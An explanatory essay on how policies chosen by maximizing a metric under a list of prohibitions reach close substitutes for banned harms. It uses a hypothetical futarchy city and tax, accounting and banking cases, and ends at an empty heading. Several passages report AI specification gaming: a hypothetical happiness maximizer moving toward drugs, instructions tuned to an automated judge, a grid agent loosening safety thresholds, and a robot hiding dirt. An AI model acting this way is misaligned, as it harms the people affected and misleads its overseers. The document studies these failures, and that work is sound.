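# Policy proposals that obey a list of prohibitions and still do the prohibited harm

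## What is a loophole-seeking policy proposal?

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which voters choose the government's goals and betting markets are used to choose the policies for reaching them. The economist Robin Hanson posted his first paper on it in 2000. The published version, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), proposes that elected representatives define an official measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. The measure, here called the metric, might be gross domestic product (GDP), average income, or a composite that includes health and leisure. A policy becomes law when the markets forecast that it will raise the metric.

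Some policies would raise almost any such metric by doing things to people that no government should do. One remedy is a written list of prohibited policies. A loophole-seeking proposal is a policy that is not on the list, raises the metric, and still does the sort of harm the list was meant to prevent. Tax codes and election laws have the same problem, but it is unusually clear in futarchy, because a proposal faces few checks besides the metric and the list before it becomes law.

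### How a proposal becomes law

Hanson describes the mechanics in a manuscript of October 2007, an earlier version of the same paper. For each proposal, an exchange runs a pair of markets, called a decision market, in an asset that pays out in proportion to the metric. Trades in the first market are void unless the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second are void if it does. A trader in the first market gets her money back if the policy is not adopted, so she has to consider only what would happen if it were. The price there should therefore settle near the value of the metric that traders expect under the policy. Hanson writes the two estimates as E[W|N] and E[W|Q], where W is welfare, N the new policy and Q the status quo. If the first is clearly higher than the second, N becomes law.

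Wickham's *Futarchy and Tyranny of the Minority* gives a numerical example. The metric is GDP per head on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proposal is a minimum wage of £15 an hour. The asset trades at £0.72 in the market that assumes the new wage and at £0.68 in the other, so the government raises the wage and the exchange refunds everyone who traded in the second market. A year later, the metric is 0.71. Someone who bought at £0.72 loses a penny a unit, and someone who bought early at £0.65 gains six pence. Traders therefore make money by forecasting the metric well, whether or not they like the policy.

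Under one illustrative set of rules from Hanson, a price is "clearly" higher if it exceeds the other by at least twice the bid-ask spread (the distance between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell) in each of two consecutive weeks. Under the same rules, anyone may propose a policy for a fee of $100,000 and gets ten times that back if the policy passes. In a later post, *Futarchy Details*, Hanson prefers to auction a limited number of proposal slots and pay the winning bidder a fraction, "maybe a third", of the market's estimate of what an approved policy is worth.

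The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned this part of the scheme in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), pointing out that there could be millions of policies to compare and that a $100,000 fee would shut many people out. Hanson has a partial answer on the fee, since the markets could approve a cheaper procedure if traders expected it to raise welfare. But both points bear on loopholes, because the space of possible policies is enormous and the people searching it would be those who can afford the stake and expect a return on it.

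Hanson's *Futarchy*, a short undated manifesto, calls the system "as yet untried". That is no longer quite right. His later post reports that MetaDAO, a blockchain organization governed by its token holders, had used decision markets for key choices for about a year and had signed up other such organizations. He also reports that a foreign government's health organization, which he does not name, had been trying the method for about as long. No country has adopted futarchy as its form of government, though The Nation (2026) still presents Hanson's idea as a plan to take over much of government.

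### Two protections for rights

One of the thirty-three objections Hanson answers in the manuscript is that nothing in the scheme guarantees basic rights. His reply is one short paragraph with two separate ideas.

The first is to include rights in the metric. The government would collect statistics on the number and types of rights violations, and the definition of welfare would give those violations a large negative weight. A policy that violated rights could then pass only if its other benefits outweighed the penalty.

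The second is to leave the metric alone and let courts reject policies that violate certain stated rights. In the fuller design at the end of the manuscript, a policy that breaches a constitutional guarantee, such as a bill of rights, cannot become law whatever the markets forecast. Hanson does not say how specific the stated rights should be. A right to "secure housing" would require much more interpretation by judges than a ban on "eviction by force". The case studied here is a fixed written list of specific prohibitions, in which each item (an enumerated constraint) identifies a kind of policy that the government may not adopt. Such a list is attractive because everybody can read it in advance, and a court can apply it without having to judge whether the markets are right about what is good for the country.

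### A city that maximizes average income

A hypothetical city of 100,000 people uses the mean income of its residents as its metric. 80,000 residents earn $50,000 a year and 20,000 earn $15,000, so the mean is $43,000. The city's list of prohibitions includes a ban on policies that evict residents from their homes by force. The city has received three proposals and can adopt only one this year. This example ignores what each would cost.

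The crudest proposal would evict 10,000 of the poorer residents. This would raise the mean income to about $46,100, but the court would reject it. Another would stop water and bus service to the districts where poorer people live. No one would be evicted, but life there would become so difficult that 9,000 people would leave. The last is a training program that would raise every poorer resident's income to $20,000.

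| Policy | Residents afterwards | Total income | Mean income | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 | $4.30 billion | $43,000 | no |
| Forced eviction | 90,000 | $4.15 billion | about $46,100 | yes |
| Withdrawal of services | 91,000 | $4.165 billion | about $45,800 | no |
| Training | 100,000 | $4.40 billion | $44,000 | no |

With eviction ruled out, the withdrawal of services has the highest forecast and becomes law. Nobody in the city earns more than before. The mean rises because people with low incomes no longer count toward it, while the city's total income falls by $135 million. Training would have given 20,000 people an extra $5,000 each. Even if the city could adopt more than one policy, the withdrawal would still pass, because Hanson's rule compares each proposal with the status quo, and the withdrawal's forecast of $45,800 is well above the status quo's $43,000.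 If the city rewarded proposers in proportion to the forecast gain, the person who proposed cutting off the water would receive nearly three times as much as the person who designed the training.

The first protection, the penalty inside the metric, has the same gap as the prohibition, because it too depends on a written description of what counts as a violation. If the city subtracts $1 from the metric for every forced eviction, the eviction policy scores about $36,100 and fails. But the withdrawal of services involves no forced evictions, so its score doesn't change. Somebody must also choose the size of the penalty. At 20 cents per eviction, the eviction policy scores about $44,100 and beats the training program.

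A fair objection is that no sensible legislature would choose mean income as its metric, and Hanson would not choose it either. One of his suggestions is to divide the population into subgroups and add up the square roots of their GDPs, which gives extra weight to gains among the poor. With the city's two income groups, this score would fall from about 80,600 to about 76,100 when services stopped, and the proposal would fail. It would also fail if the metric were total income, unless 9,000 newcomers earning $50,000 each moved into the empty homes. Total income would then rise to about $4.6 billion, more than training achieves. Even that version would fail under the square-root metric. A better metric can therefore remove some loopholes, but to remove the whole problem it would have to measure every interest that the list protects, and the list would then hardly be needed. Hanson accepts that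 measured welfare will always differ somewhat from actual welfare and that speculators will approve policies that widen the difference. He thinks the problem is often manageable, as it is when firms pay managers by results.

### The definition

A proposal is loophole-seeking if it meets three conditions:

1. It violates no enumerated constraint, on an ordinary reading of the words.
2. It would raise the metric, honestly measured.
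3. It would harm a protected interest, meaning an interest that the drafters wrote at least one of the constraints to safeguard.

The withdrawal of services meets all of them. The ban on forced eviction exists so that people can count on keeping their homes, and 9,000 people have lost theirs.

Forced eviction fails the first condition because it openly violates the list, and the list works as intended. A hidden violation fails it too. If a proposal offers "relocation assistance" but in practice sends bailiffs, a court that learns the facts can strike it down under the existing wording. With the withdrawal of services, the sponsor could publish every detail and the court would still find no item on the list that covers it.

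The word "honestly" in the second condition excludes falsified measurement. Suppose the city reclassified the same 9,000 people as temporary visitors and dropped them from the income statistics. The mean would be the same $45,800, but nobody would have moved. To prevent such falsification, Hanson suggests that several agencies collect the same data, with the median of their results as the official figure, and that the markets not be used to approve a policy that substantially changes how welfare is measured. Neither remedy would prevent the withdrawal of services. Every agency would count the remaining residents correctly and arrive at the same number.

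The third condition distinguishes evasion from innovation. Suppose the city offers the tenants of a decaying block new flats beside a training college, with secure leases and the right to refuse, and incomes rise. The drafters of the eviction ban never thought of such a scheme. Because it moves people out of their homes, it is closer to the wording of the ban than a cut in bus service is, but it leaves everyone's housing at least as secure as before. A court that tried to close loopholes by striking down whatever resembled a prohibited policy would therefore block the new flats and might well allow the water cut.

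The third condition also ties the term to the list. If no constraint concerns parks, a plan to sell them all may be dreadful, but it exploits an omission rather than a loophole, because the drafters never tried to protect parks. Hanson describes a borderline case in *Futarchy Details*. He imagines an organization whose metric is the capital that people invest in it, with $100 invested so far. Someone offers to invest $1 more in exchange for 60% of the ownership. If nothing else changes, invested capital rises to $101 and the markets approve, but the original owners are left with 40%, worth about $40. Hanson calls this kind of redistribution the hardest issue he knows of in the design of futarchy, and he is not sure what to do about it. The organization he describes has no rule on the matter, so the proposal exploits an omission. If a rule prohibited confiscating an owner's shares and the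 newcomer received his 60% as newly issued shares, the proposal would meet the definition.

Wickham describes a similar raid with a different outcome. Holders of 51% of a company's tokens swap them for a new token, then vote to transfer the whole company to the new token's holders, leaving the other 49% with nothing. He considered a permanent constitutional ban on such votes but found it extremely difficult to enforce in code. He instead proposes a betting market with veto power that uses the old token's price as its metric. That price would fall to zero if the raid succeeded, so traders would bet against the raid. This metric reflects the loss the ban was meant to prevent, whereas the metric in Hanson's organization, total investment, does not depend on who owns what. The second and third conditions can both be met only if the metric omits the harm, or includes it but gains elsewhere outweigh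 it.

### A disputed case

The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about what a prohibition protects. Suppose that instead of cutting services, the city offers $20,000 to any poorer resident who will move away permanently, and 9,000 accept. Mean income rises to $45,800, as before. The payments total $180 million, but a metric of residents' incomes does not include them. Nobody has used force, so the policy is not on the list of prohibitions.

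Whether the buyout harms a protected interest depends on what the eviction ban is for. If the ban protects people from losing a home against their will, the buyout is an ordinary policy, perhaps even a generous one, because those who left chose to. But the ban may instead protect the place of poorer people in the city, so that a majority cannot improve the city's statistics by getting rid of them. In that case, paying them to leave does the prohibited harm, and some of it falls on the 11,000 who stayed, as their schools and shops lose half the people who use them.

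Both readings are reasonable, and neither the words "evict by force" nor the definition settles which is right. The definition probably shouldn't settle this, since the disagreement is about the purpose of the ban, which no definition of a loophole can supply. But the definition does narrow the argument to that purpose, because both sides can agree on the first two conditions and on most of the facts. The drafters could have answered the remaining question with a sentence next to the ban stating the interest it was meant to protect.

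### Why the definition leaves out intent

A loophole-seeking proposal can come from someone who intends the harm or from someone who doesn't, because none of the conditions concerns the proposer's state of mind. An engineer might propose closing the oldest water mains and the emptiest bus routes purely to save money, and a landlord might propose the same policy to drive out the poor. The same 9,000 people would leave in either case. If the definition required intent to harm, it would cover the landlord's proposal but not the engineer's, and the tenants' protection would depend on who submitted the policy.

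Intent also matters very little in decision markets, because the price reflects the effect traders expect a policy to have on the metric. A trader who buys on the forecast that mean income will rise need not know or care why anyone proposed the policy. Hanson remarks that an unclear proposal might be a sloppy but sincere attempt to raise welfare or an insincere attempt to slip something through, and that in either case traders would average over the likely interpretations of the text.

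Intent may still matter for other purposes. A city might reasonably fine the landlord and not the engineer, and evidence of a plan to drive people out would help a court predict the effect of a bland budget measure. But there may also be no relevant intent. A consultant could run ten thousand variants of the city budget through a forecasting model and submit the one with the highest score, without learning that it achieves that score by emptying a neighborhood.

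## Why does a search for the highest score settle next to a prohibition?

In the city example, the city obeyed the ban on forced eviction but then drove out 9,000 people by cutting off their water and bus service. Eviction and service cuts both raise the mean income by removing poorer residents from the count. A search for the highest permitted score will often end at a policy that closely resembles one the list has ruled out. Writers on AI safety call such a policy the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option closest to a banned one that serves the same goal and that the ban does not cover.

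### The argument and its preconditions

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, illustrates the idea with an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it begins planning to give people heroin. They penalize that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily.

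A search picks option X because X leads to a goal. Someone then bans X by describing it, but the features in the description are usually not the ones that made X lead to the goal. So some other option, X′, lacks the described features but still leads to the goal almost as well. The search still favors whatever leads to the goal, so it picks X′.

Arbital also describes the problem as a series of rounds. In round i, the system's preferences U_i lead it to an option X_i that people dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which produces new preferences U_i+1, and the system behaves acceptably. Then the set of available options grows, and the system settles on X_i+1, which differs from X_i just enough to avoid P_i. Because new options can appear, a list can fail even if its drafters made no mistake. It can cover every harmful policy known today and still miss one invented next year.

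The pattern depends on three preconditions. One is that the search chooses options for their consequences, or by some other criterion that a similar option would also satisfy. A policy market meets this precondition because a policy's method affects the price only through its effect on the metric. Hanson would define welfare "primarily in terms of outcomes desired", but outcomes could include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The metric could therefore subtract points for forced evictions, but that penalty would cover only forced evictions.

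The domain must also have too many options for anyone to list every close substitute for the banned one. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, so a programmer who bans the center can check whether any other square works almost as well. A city government can change its budget, building code, bus timetable, school boundaries and thousands of other things, in any combination, so no drafter could check every alternative to a banned policy.

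Finally, the people who write the bans must lack a complete statement of what they value. Chess is far too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly and therefore doesn't need to keep patching the program's idea of a good position. Futarchy has no such definition of welfare, and the existence of a list of prohibitions is itself evidence that voters think the metric incomplete. (They might have other reasons for a list, such as distrust of the forecasts.)

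One commenter on the Arbital entry thought the worry was rather beside the point, because he expected sensible researchers to avoid the design it applies to. A system that maximizes one thing and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties looked "totally doomed" to him for many reasons. That may be a fair defense of the researchers, but a futarchy with a list of prohibitions has the design he dismissed, so the worry still applies to it.

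### Maximizing over everything except the list

Let Π be the set of all policies that anyone might propose, L the set of listed ones, and M(π) the forecast value of the metric under policy π. If the government can adopt one policy, it adopts

π* = the policy in Π \ L with the highest M(π),

where Π \ L means everything in Π that is not in L. Harm appears nowhere in this expression. The list affects the result only by deleting members of Π, and a deletion does not change the score of any policy that remains. When L deletes the highest-scoring policy, the next highest becomes law.

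The formula also contains no measure of distance, so "nearest" is a prediction about where the next-highest score usually lies. In the city, M depends on who remains to be counted, and the ban is on using force. A policy that makes the same people leave without force therefore keeps nearly all of the score. If a very different policy had the next-highest score, the search would select it instead.

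Suppose the city keeps adding bans. After the withdrawal of water and buses, the council bans cutting off services to an inhabited district. Someone then proposes a minimum size for rented flats. Most of the cheap ones would become illegal to let when the current leases end, so 8,500 people would have to leave. The council bans that too. The next proposal would move schools and clinics out of the poorer districts, causing 8,000 people to leave the city.

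| Policy | Poorer residents who leave | Mean income | When it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced eviction | 10,000 | about $46,100 | with no bans |
| Withdrawal of services | 9,000 | about $45,800 | after one ban |
| Minimum flat size | 8,500 | about $45,600 | after two bans |
| Removal of schools and clinics | 8,000 | about $45,400 | after three bans |
| Training | 0 | $44,000 | after a ban on every route above $44,000 |

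The three bans have reduced the number of displaced people only from 10,000 to 8,000, and the training program still scores $1,400 below the best policy the bans allow. The list protects the residents only if it bans every harmful policy that scores higher than the best harmless one. With these incomes, any policy that makes at least 3,449 poorer people leave scores higher than training, so the drafters would have to foresee every way a city could do that.

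Hanson's own rule is a harder test for the list because it compares each proposal only with the status quo. When one poorer resident leaves, the mean rises by 28 cents, and the list would need to cover every policy that displaces residents and beats $43,000 by the margin the rule requires.

How much this matters depends on how many routes there are between $44,000 and $45,400. If the next-best way of driving people out would displace only 3,000, a fourth ban would be enough. If there are hundreds of ways, each displacing slightly fewer people than the last, the district will be empty before the council can ban them all. The formal argument doesn't show which is true of real cities. Arbital cites people who barely stay within the letter of a new law as evidence that close substitutes are common, and the history of taxation and banking is a better test than an imaginary city.

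### Innocent proposals give the same result

A large enough pool of sincere proposals is likely to include the kind of harmful policy that a scheming landlord would submit. Suppose that one sincere proposal in 500 would, unknown to its author, drive out enough poorer people to score higher than training. If each proposal carries this risk independently, the chance that the pool contains at least one such proposal is about 18% with 100 proposals and about 86% with 1,000. Whenever it does, the highest score goes to a policy that displaces people, because no harmless policy in the city scores above $44,000. A schemer could get the same result with one proposal, and a rule requiring good faith would exclude the schemer but would not change these percentages.

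A developer can raise a language model's scores by retraining it, rewriting its instructions, or generating many answers and keeping the one that scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that all three can exploit a flaw in the scoring, even if the optimizer does not understand the flaw. In one case, revising a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

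Unlike a schemer, a process that keeps the best of n answers can only return one of those n, so if nobody submits a policy that displaces people, the markets cannot choose one. The size and variety of the pool therefore matter. Hanson prefers to auction a limited number of proposal slots, which would make the pool smaller. But the winners would be the bidders who expected the largest share of a measured gain, so the auction would do part of the searching before the markets opened.

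### What happens to goals the metric leaves out

Economists studied a similar problem in wages long before anyone applied it to AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides his effort among several tasks, only some of which his employer can measure. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

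The formal result concerns a builder remodeling a home. He spends effort t₁ on care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure, and t₂ on finishing by the deadline, which the owner can measure. His pay is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The model makes the strong assumption that the job is worthless to the owner if the builder takes no care, however fast he finishes. It also assumes, just as strongly, that the builder minds only how many hours he works in total and is willing to work some hours without a bonus.

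Under these assumptions the best value of α is zero. With any positive bonus, the builder earns extra only for time spent on speed, so he spends no time on care and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time and will follow the owner's instructions. This result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion, the usual explanation for fixed wages. The result weakens if the tasks support each other. For example, rewarding test scores would be more attractive if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

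A city could copy the fixed wage by paying proposers a flat fee instead of a bonus. But the adoption rule would stay the same, so the city would still adopt whichever submitted proposal had the highest forecast.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also model an employer who bans activities, and in their model the bans work. The worker has a finite pool of private activities, such as personal phone calls. The employer knows all of them and can forbid any of them, but can't limit the time spent on those allowed. When the employer forbids one, the worker moves all of its time to the employer's task and none to other private activities, because the time he spends on each depends only on the bonus rate and not on what else is allowed. The policy market lacks both features. Nobody knows the full pool of policies, and banning eviction promoted its closest substitute.

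*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how badly things can go when an objective omits something. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy that increases with only J of the attributes, where J < L.

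They first prove that if the robot's changes converge on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. In the city, a search with no limit on displacement would end with all 20,000 poorer residents gone and a mean income of $50,000.

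A further theorem gives the conditions under which the true value of the outcome falls below any given level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this. In the paper's example, a website's operator cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but optimizes only the first two. Whichever pair the operator chooses, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, so a voter who judged the metric by its early results would probably approve of it.

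Both theorems assume that giving up some of an omitted good always frees resources for a measured one. This is true of water mains and bus routes, which cost money, but may not be true of a right that costs nothing to respect. The theorems also describe a robot that pursues its proxy to the limit, whereas a government adopts policies one at a time and can stop.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A list of prohibitions is meant to do something similar, but it blocks only particular methods of lowering an attribute, and the level can still fall by other methods. Fixing the level itself requires somebody to know all the omitted attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. Their other remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers what people currently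 care about most. They can guarantee improvement this way only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is revised. A council that revised its metric every year would notice the empty district only after the 9,000 had left.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the difficulty with bans is the number of possible failures, although a designer can usually patch any single failure once someone has identified it. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and loses points for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

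Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's true preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a very capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far safe performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by optimizing an objective chosen in ignorance. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must also rank the alternatives.

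If safe performance is 0.5 on their scale, performance under the ignorant objective is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is about as much text as a short novel, which a legislature could easily produce. Marklund and colleagues reach an impossibly large figure because they suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that an objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is far too pessimistic about human values.

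The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem. Some version of the objective produces better results than no optimization, however little information the objective carries, provided that the agent pursues it weakly enough. Capping the number of proposals is a crude way to weaken the search. In the earlier illustration, reducing the pool from 1,000 proposals to 100 lowered the chance of a displacing policy from 86% to 18%, but it would also have lost the city some good ideas.

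### When a short list is enough

The argument fails when one of its premises does, and there are ordinary cases in which that happens.

The domain can be small. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor registers the cell as clean either way. The real objective is the number of units that reach the bin.

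Osei first trained the robot on the sensor's count alone. It finished with a count of 23, having put two units of dirt under rugs and none in the bin. She then retrained it with a penalty for covering dirt or ending an episode still carrying some. The robot stopped covering dirt and still reached a count of 23, but on the real objective, delivering dirt to the bin, it improved only from zero units to two of the four.

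Penalties could work here because the list was complete. Dirt can leave the sensor's view in only three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it or ends up still holding it. The last two are dishonest, and the penalty applied to both. Osei can therefore prove that the gain in the sensor's count always equals the number of deliveries plus penalized acts. No drafter could prove anything similar about the ways people lose their homes.

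The experiment is weak evidence even for small domains. It comes from a single-author preprint, uses one layout, and reports one final run of each robot. Half of each batch of the second robot's training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and it trained for 800 episodes while the first trained for 500, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Osei concludes that the second robot had stopped using both exploits, but her figures show one remaining penalty, which means it was still holding a unit of dirt when time ran out, though it may have been carrying the dirt to the bin.

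Another advantage of the grid was that honest cleaning scored nearly as well as cheating. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written honest program averaged a count of 23.9, compared with 24.0 for one that covered everything. Once the penalty made covering unattractive, the robot could still get a high count without a new trick.

If training raised poorer residents' incomes to $30,600 instead of $20,000, mean income would be slightly higher than under forced eviction, and training would score highest even without bans. After the three bans, raising those incomes to $27,200 would be enough. So a ban that fails to stop displacement today still lowers the score that a harmless policy has to reach. Money spent on finding better harmless policies may protect tenants as well as drafting more bans would.

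A list can also be short when the harm it prevents is unrelated to the metric. Suppose the city bans the publication of residents' medical records. Publishing them would not raise anyone's income, so nobody gains by looking for a close substitute after the ban. Wahi gives the mathematical version, in which a score that is wrong by the same amount for every option still ranks the options correctly, so choosing the highest does no damage. But the budget can connect the harm to the metric. Secure storage costs money, and a city that neglected it could spend the savings on raising incomes.

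### Learning the point of a ban from examples

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a system could treat its bans as examples of a more general rule. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner then forbids blue, red and black. Armstrong wants the robot to work out what the bans are all meant to prevent and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. He hoped that a system with enough bans of different kinds could infer restrictions that nobody had written down. In the city example, a court or a machine using this method would read the bans on eviction, on cutting off services and on minimum flat sizes, and strike down the removal of the schools without waiting for a fourth ban.

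The "white vases" example exaggerates the need for learning, because no legislature writes bans that narrow. But the eviction ban was general, covering every tenant, street and method of force, and it still did not cover the withdrawal of water.

Whether the learning would succeed is less clear. According to Arbital, no set of examples written by people would probably cover all the ways in which an option can be bad. The set of molecules that the word "poisonous" describes, for example, has a very complicated boundary, and a few labeled poisons do not reveal where it lies. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to a learner that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. This learner needs information about groups instead of single outcomes, which can greatly reduce the total it needs. They argue that the total would still be enormous, because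 similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, so when one is out of reach, the rest of its group usually is too. This argument assumes that nothing is learned between groups, but people plainly do learn across very different cases, as when a tenant who has lost her water sees what that has in common with eviction.

Armstrong himself asked whether a system could learn the general rule without also learning to manipulate the people who write the patches. Every ban in the city followed a complaint, so a system learning from the bans might infer that the council dislikes policies people complain about, and select policies whose victims are too scattered to complain.

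The examples may also fit more than one rule. The eviction ban can be read as allowing the $20,000 buyout or as forbidding it. All three bans are consistent with both readings, and more bans of the same kind would not show a learner which to adopt.

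## What did taxpayers, banks and manufacturers do when specific practices were banned?

The city's bans failed because each one allowed a close substitute. How often real laws do the same is an empirical question. In tax, company accounts and banking, lawyers and accountants look for substitutes on behalf of clients who profit from them, without ranking every option by formula.

### Keeping to the letter of the law

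McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay while complaining, or illegally hide income. Those with enough money or expertise can also have lawyers change the legal form of what they do, so that a costly rule no longer covers it or a favorable one does. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which follows the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. It is safer than fraud because a taxpayer whose scheme fails in court has at least made a legal argument, which gives some protection from the penalties and stigma of evasion.

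People practice creative compliance by using gaps, exemptions, and precise definitions or thresholds in the law. Where there is a gap, a taxpayer can ask "where does it say I can't do that?" Where there is an exemption, people can rearrange their affairs to fit it, and a precise definition or threshold lets them work out exactly how much they have to change. McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well where the rules are rigid, although regulators often worry that people will exploit vague laws. If she is right, a list of constraints is poor protection against it.

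In one of her examples, when the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement and heated the same rooms. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and, as a commercial enterprise, reclaimed it. It then sold the hot water to the residence. Water was exempt from VAT, so nobody bore the tax.

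Legal scholars have a related term, regulatory arbitrage, for restructuring an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule while its economic effect stays much the same. In "Regulatory Arbitrage", the tax scholar Victor Fleischer traces the opportunity to a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, according to the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). The boiler sale fits both terms. A company that moves its legal home to a country with lighter rules also engages in regulatory arbitrage, but it may be doing what that country's legislators hoped for.

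### Fine wine and orphan subsidiaries

British employers and employees both pay national insurance, a levy on earnings. Financial firms avoided it by paying part of people's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which the levy did not cover and which employees could sell at once. The government then extended the levy to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Employers switched to fine wine, which also has a clear market value and is easy to sell, but does not trade on a recognised exchange.

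Employers had chosen shares because they were nearly as good as cash, but the amendment described shares by where people trade them. Employers could therefore use anything else that was nearly as good as cash. The case is good evidence of how a substitute works, but McBarnet gives no dates or sums for the wine bonuses, so it doesn't show how much revenue the government lost.

Her other main example comes from company accounts. A parent company has to publish accounts that include the profits, losses and debts of its subsidiaries, so that investors and lenders can see the whole group. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. In the 1980s, many well-known British companies kept debts and risky ventures out of their accounts by setting up "orphan subsidiaries", which they controlled but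 which met neither test.

In a simple version, B issued two types of shares in equal amounts. A bought one type and its bank bought the other, so A did not own more than half. Each appointed half the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so on a board of four, A's directors would outvote the bank's by four to two.

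A successful prosecution made it easier to defend leaving orphan subsidiaries out of group accounts. In the Argyll case of 1981, a court convicted directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it, although they argued that they already controlled it in substance. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the statutory definitions. Users of orphan subsidiaries later cited both the case and the statement to argue that a parent was legally required to leave out a company that did not meet the definition.

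The Companies Act 1989 replaced the narrow tests with a broader one based on whether the parent had a "participating interest" in the other company and actually exercised control over it. Parliament deliberately did not define these words further. Companies responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each own half of a third. Each claims not to actually control the venture, so the venture's debts appear in neither company's accounts.

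The new test still made avoidance harder. An orphan subsidiary gave one company complete control, with a friendly bank holding the other seats. A deadlocked venture needs a partner that has an equal say, or at least appears to an auditor to have one, and many parent companies would not want such a partner.

### Credit lines that last 364 days

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first international standard was the 1988 Basel I accord, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, to apply in full from the end of 1992. It also covered promises to lend. A credit line of more than a year counted at 50% of its unused amount. Lines of up to a year counted at zero, as did lines of any length that the bank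 could cancel unconditionally at any time.

Suppose a bank offers an ordinary company a $100 million credit line, which the company has not yet used. The bank needs $4 million of capital (8% of half the amount) if the line runs for two years, but none if it runs for 364 days.

Liberty Street Economics' *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018) reports that 364-day lines were rare until the early 1990s and became common soon after American banks began applying the accord. The fee for keeping a short line open fell, relative to longer lines, by 5 or 6 hundredths of a percentage point, or roughly 15% of the average fee. The interest margin on money that borrowers drew also fell. *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the study behind these figures, found no such pattern among lines of between one and two years, which all fell under the same capital rule. This makes a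 general shift in the market a less likely explanation.

To use the substitute, the banks accepted these lower prices, which Liberty Street Economics estimates cost them at least four cents for every dollar of capital they avoided. Borrowers would want some compensation, since a bank can decline to renew a line that ends next year. The later version of the study, *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2024), reports that banks with less capital responded more strongly, and those are presumably the banks whose capital a regulator would most want to increase.

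The short lines may have removed some risk, because a bank gets a chance each year to stop lending to a failing borrower. A 364-day line is safer than a five-year line but hardly safer than a 366-day line, which would have required $4 million more.

Basel II, which regulators finalized in June 2004, counted most short lines at 20%, so the line in the example would need $1.6 million of capital. Short lines became relatively more expensive again, and their popularity began to decline in 2004 or 2005, although American regulators did not approve their final rules until November 2007. The threshold now mattered less, but banks could still design lines to qualify for the zero rate, which Basel II kept for lines that a bank can cancel without notice and extended to lines that end automatically if the borrower's finances deteriorate.

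### Who paid when the conduits failed?

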